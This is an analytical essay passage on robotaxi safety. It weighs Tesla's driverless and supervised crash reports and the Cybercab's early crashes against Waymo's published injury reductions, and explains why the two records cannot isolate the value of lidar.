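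On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. It gave no breakdown, and Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the total might include rides with safety monitors or even testing before paid rides began. If all 10 million were driverless, the fleet would have had to cover about 127,000 miles a day in October and November, more than five times its pace from late July to the end of September. With the 1,300 cars listed by a crowd-sourced tracker, each would have had to average about 98 miles a day. A busy taxi could cover that distance, but the total more likely includes supervised miles.

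Injuries allow a rough comparison with human drivers. One of the 24 driverless crashes injured somebody. In Austin, where the service began, human drivers have an estimated 2.09 injury crashes per million miles based on IIHS's data (corrected for unreported crashes) and 3.25 based on Waymo's. At those rates, they would have about 4 or 6.5 injury crashes over 2 million miles. If Tesla's cars were only as safe as those drivers, the chance of their having at most one injury crash over that distance would be 8% at the first rate and 1% at the second.

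This is mildly encouraging for Tesla, but it depends on a newsletter's mileage estimate and on one reported injury. A second reported injury would raise the 8% to 21%. The fleet has also driven partly outside Austin and has stayed off some of the fastest roads. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* that a Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, took the longer route because it could not yet use highways.

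### What happened in the crashes

Crash counts include every kind of contact, so the descriptions are more informative than the totals. For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator to redact all of its crash descriptions, calling them confidential business information. It then refiled them in full. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* prints all of them, from July 2025 to March 2026. All 17 crashes involved Model Ys in Austin with a safety monitor on board. The table sorts the crashes by what happened.

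| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped or creeping forward | 7 |
| The software drove the car into something stationary | 5 |
| A remote operator drove into something | 2 |
| A car reversed into the Tesla's path, or a dog ran into it | 2 |
| A tyre burst on uneven pavement and the car then touched a kerb | 1 |

The first row includes the only injury that led to hospital care, which happened when an SUV rear-ended a car moving at 2 mph in a turning lane. Other drivers also cause many of Waymo's collisions. Cautious driving may make such collisions more likely, since a following driver may not expect the car to stop, but being rear-ended at a red light is not evidence of how well the cameras work.

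In the five crashes in the second row, the cars hit a metal chain across a car-park entrance, a trailer hitch sticking out into a street, a wooden pole, a kerb and the bed of a parked tow truck. The highest speed was 18 mph, and nobody was hurt. Most of the crashes were failures to judge the position of something thin, low or overhanging within a few metres of the car, some of them while reversing. None involved an exotic situation that demanded an understanding of the world.

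Electrek's editor suspects that radar and ultrasonic sensors would have helped. This is convincing for the pole, which the car backed into at 1 mph, because parking sensors are meant to prevent such crashes. It is less convincing for the hitch, which caught the side mirror at 18 mph and may have been too high for a bumper sensor to detect. A person can also misjudge a hitch. Both crashes were minor, but they fit the evidence that camera software is worst at judging distance, and Tesla had removed the ultrasonic sensors that measured it at close range.

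A later crash shows how misleading an injury category can be. In September 2026 a Model Y robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole near roadworks at about 29 mph, and one of its two riders said they had sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* gives the official category as a minor injury with hospitalisation. This crash is probably the one driverless injury crash in Motorhead's tally.

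NHTSA warns in its summary of the data that the reports may be incomplete or unverified, and that companies differ in how much their cars record. According to NHTSA's account of the current order, companies must also correct a report within a month if they learn something materially new, such as the extent of the damage or whether the automation was on. These corrections mean that a tally made in November can change by January without any new crash.

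### The Cybercab's first eight crashes

The production Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla put a small number into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's audit notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The agency opened the audit the same day to examine how Tesla certified a car without manual controls as meeting federal standards. The audit does not cover how the car drives.

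NHTSA's data release of 16 November included eight Cybercab crashes. According to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026), four involved driverless cars in Austin and four involved test cars with steering wheels, pedals and a human supervisor.

The four driverless incidents all happened at 5 mph or less. One car hit a pothole, another crossed a pavement and dropped off the kerb at 3 mph, and other vehicles hit the remaining two, one in a car park and one in traffic. On this account, only the drop off the kerb was clearly the car's own error, though a careful driver might have avoided the pothole too.

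The four crashes with a test driver happened in Austin, Tampa, Philadelphia and Lehi, Utah. In Lehi, a Cybercab hit an SUV at 11 mph. In Philadelphia, a Cybercab collided with a car at 53 mph on a highway, according to AutoPro's Vietnamese report *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026). Tesla redacted its descriptions of all four crashes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software, the test driver or somebody else was to blame. AutoPro takes the 53 mph crash as a sign that high speed is Tesla's greatest technical obstacle, but one crash of unknown cause is weak evidence for that. A Cybercab also lost a whole door panel in a crash in Philadelphia, where Tesla has no permit to run robotaxis. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash*, could not establish fault there either.

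News reports of the same NHTSA data differ on injuries. Loynds describes a 5 mph crash in Austin that caused a minor injury and a hospital visit, but doesn't make clear whether the car was driverless or on a test drive. AutoPro states that nobody was hurt in the driverless crashes, and Webtekno's Turkish report, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, places both injury crashes among the test drives. Since these two reports agree, the four driverless crashes probably caused no injuries.

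Eight crashes "in two months" may also understate the pace, because Motorhead's tally of the latest reports stops at the end of September and the eight probably happened in less time. But without Cybercab mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate for either group of four, and combining the groups would mix a driverless taxi service with supervised testing in other states.

Crash reports also miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In October NHTSA began to consider a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, both Model Ys and Cybercabs, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes, and the petitioner's evidence consists of links to three videos. Waymo's cars similarly broke an important rule about school buses many times before any collision.

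### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla's supervised cars cover far more miles, and Tesla advertises that FSD (Supervised) has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead disputes this figure, and there are three good reasons to doubt that it measures how well the software drives.

Crashes per mile differ between highways and ordinary roads, so the mix of roads affects the average. Suppose human drivers have 2 major crashes per million miles on ordinary roads and 0.5 on highways. Drivers who cover 70% of their miles on ordinary roads average 1.55. A system that is as safe as they are on each kind of road, but covers 42% of its miles on ordinary roads, averages 1.13 and looks 27% safer.

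The 42% is a real figure from Tesla's October 2026 report, according to Motorhead, and is up from 36% in November 2025. The newsletter treats the falling number of miles between collisions as evidence that FSD has become less safe. In the example, however, going from 36% to 42% raises the average collision rate from 1.04 to 1.13 even if everyone drives as well as before, so the road mix accounts for some of the decline as well as some of the original advantage. It can't account for a ninefold advantage, because even a car that never left the highway would look only about three times safer in the example.

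The definition of a crash can make a bigger difference. Waymo's published comparison, discussed in the next part, implies that human drivers in its cities have about 1.6 crashes per million miles in which an airbag opens. IIHS found that human drivers have 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles. Comparing a car's airbag crashes with people's police-reportable crashes would make the car look about two and a half times safer than it is.

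Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was on in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's order requires companies to report crashes if it was on in the thirty seconds before. Five seconds is long enough to include crashes in which the driver grabs the wheel at the last moment, so Tesla's rule is more reasonable than critics sometimes suggest.

The human supervisor is the most serious problem. If the software makes a dangerous error once every e miles, and the driver catches a share q of those errors, the crash rate is

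(1 − q)/e.

Suppose cars using FSD under a driver's supervision have one major collision every 5 million miles. If drivers catch 90% of the errors that would cause such a collision, the software makes one of these errors every 500,000 miles. If they catch 99%, it makes one every 50,000 miles, which would be disastrous in a car with nobody to take over. The published collision rate can't show which is the case. Drivers can also switch FSD off when the road looks difficult, and any crash more than a few seconds later counts as human driving.

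NHTSA's crash data don't show whether Tesla's driver assistance has become less safe. The newsletter Motorhead counts 950 crashes from January to September 2026 in which the system was on and an airbag opened, 414 of them off highways. Its growth rates imply about 350 such crashes in the same months of 2025. There were therefore about 2.7 times as many crashes in 2026, and the cars became less safe only if supervised mileage grew by a smaller factor. The reports also cover Autopilot, which drivers use mostly on highways, so dividing the count by FSD's mileage would not give FSD's crash rate.

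Fatal crashes are the hardest to study. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three more fatal crashes in the United States in which Tesla reported that Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD) was on. A system that was on did not necessarily cause the crash, and readers can't judge whether it did because the descriptions in the federal records are redacted.

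Tesla could answer most of this by comparing the same cars on the same roads with FSD on and off, and by publishing how often drivers intervene to prevent a collision. Even then, the results would apply to a person and a computer driving together, which may well be safer than either alone.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

According to Waymo, its driverless cars had driven 271 million miles by the end of June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes its cars were in, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

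A reader can work out the approximate counts from the published reductions. The last column of the table shows how far the reduction could vary by chance, given the size of Waymo's count.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction | Range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78–86% |
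| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The expected numbers are less certain than chance variation alone implies, because Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers are higher than IIHS's, by a factor of 3.6 in San Francisco. If the true benchmark were half of Waymo's, the reduction would still be 64% for injuries and about 90% for serious injuries. In IIHS's own comparison, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) puts the human driving in that comparison at about 222 billion miles, so almost all the chance variation comes from the 64 Waymo crashes. The difference is still far too large to be luck.

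Waymo researchers published the most detailed peer-reviewed analysis in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers an earlier 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. According to Waymo, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. Waymo based its human benchmarks on surface streets because its cars then did little freeway driving.

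eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that suspected serious injuries fell by 85% in the study. At the benchmark rate implied by the later data, human drivers would have had about 12 such crashes in 56.7 million miles, so an 85% reduction means Waymo had about two. A count of two is compatible with a true average of about 0.2 to 7, so the reduction could be between roughly 40% and 98%. Data from nearly five times the mileage has since narrowed that range and raised the estimated reduction.

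The results have been steady for the more common injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* recounts that a study by some of the same researchers found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes at 7.1 million miles. The reduction is now 82%. If the early figure had been due to luck, it would have shrunk as the miles accumulated.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* also offers a check that works for companies that do not publish their mileage. If one type of crash falls faster than the total, its share of the remaining crashes must fall. For example, if intersection crashes make up a quarter of injury crashes involving human drivers, and they fall by 96% while the total falls by 80%, they will make up 5% of the crashes that remain. The check does not measure the overall crash rate. The paper's data stop in 2024, before Tesla's service began.

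Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) points out, and more miles of the same kind won't remove that limit on the 271 million miles. The figures also end in June 2026, so they leave out the autumn incidents in closed freeway lanes, in which nobody was hurt. The distance is just short of the 275 million miles in RAND's example, which would be enough only if nobody had died in any crash involving the cars. Waymo's evidence on deaths is therefore still thin, though its evidence on injuries is strong.

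### Why the two records don't isolate the sensors

The difference between Waymo's record and Tesla's does not measure the value of lidar, because the two services differ in too many other ways.

| | Tesla's driverless service | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras | Cameras, lidar and radar |
| Stored maps | Avoids relying on detailed ones | Detailed maps of every service area |
| Fast roads | Cybercabs could not use highways in September 2026 | Used freeways until November 2026 |
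| Remote staff | May drive the car at up to 10 mph | Advise the car, which drives itself |
| Driverless miles | Nearly 2 million to September 2026 | 271 million to June 2026 |

The companies also use different software and have had different amounts of time to correct it. According to Kothari, Waymo took ten years to cover its first 10 million autonomous miles and one more year to cover the next 10 million. Tesla claims it reached 10 million about 18 months after its service opened, but it had already spent years developing FSD in customers' cars.

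Waymo and Cruise both ran driverless cars with lidar, radar and cameras in San Francisco. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that Waymo's cars had about 14 crashes per million miles, fewer than the human benchmark, while Cruise's had about 60, well above it. The two companies drove different hours and streets, and the mileage was small, about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. Still, two fleets with the same kinds of sensor had crash rates that differed by a factor of about four, so a gap of that size between Tesla and Waymo would not have to be due to lidar.

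Tesla's 12 reported crashes per million driverless miles are close to Waymo's 14 at a similar stage. This doesn't prove that the cars were equally good, because Austin's streets are easier than San Francisco's, NHTSA has since changed its reporting rules, and both counts include trivial contacts. IIHS filtered such contacts out of its Waymo study. Filtering Tesla's reports the same way, and using monthly driverless mileage from the company, would be more informative than any of the current totals.

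Waymo's cars rely on cameras and software to interpret much of a street scene, such as traffic lights and gestures. Their low injury rate is good evidence that a machine can do this part of driving well enough for city streets, which supports half of the extraction premise. It doesn't test the other half, recovering distance and spotting dark or faint objects from images, because the cars also use lidar and radar for those tasks.

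Tesla's record shows that a camera-only car can carry passengers through a city without a driver. To show that its cars drive as well as people, Tesla would have to specify which drivers it is comparing them with and record enough miles. On Waymo's benchmark, people have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a camera-only fleet would need about 14 million driverless miles without such a crash to show that it is no worse. Tesla's 10 million miles would fall short even if all of them had been driverless. The miles would also have to include plenty of night driving, because a fleet that drives mostly in daylight or on lit streets could pass this test with little exposure to the conditions in which cameras are weakest. Tesla at first stopped its Austin cars at 11 p.m. but, according to Loynds, now runs them at all hours.
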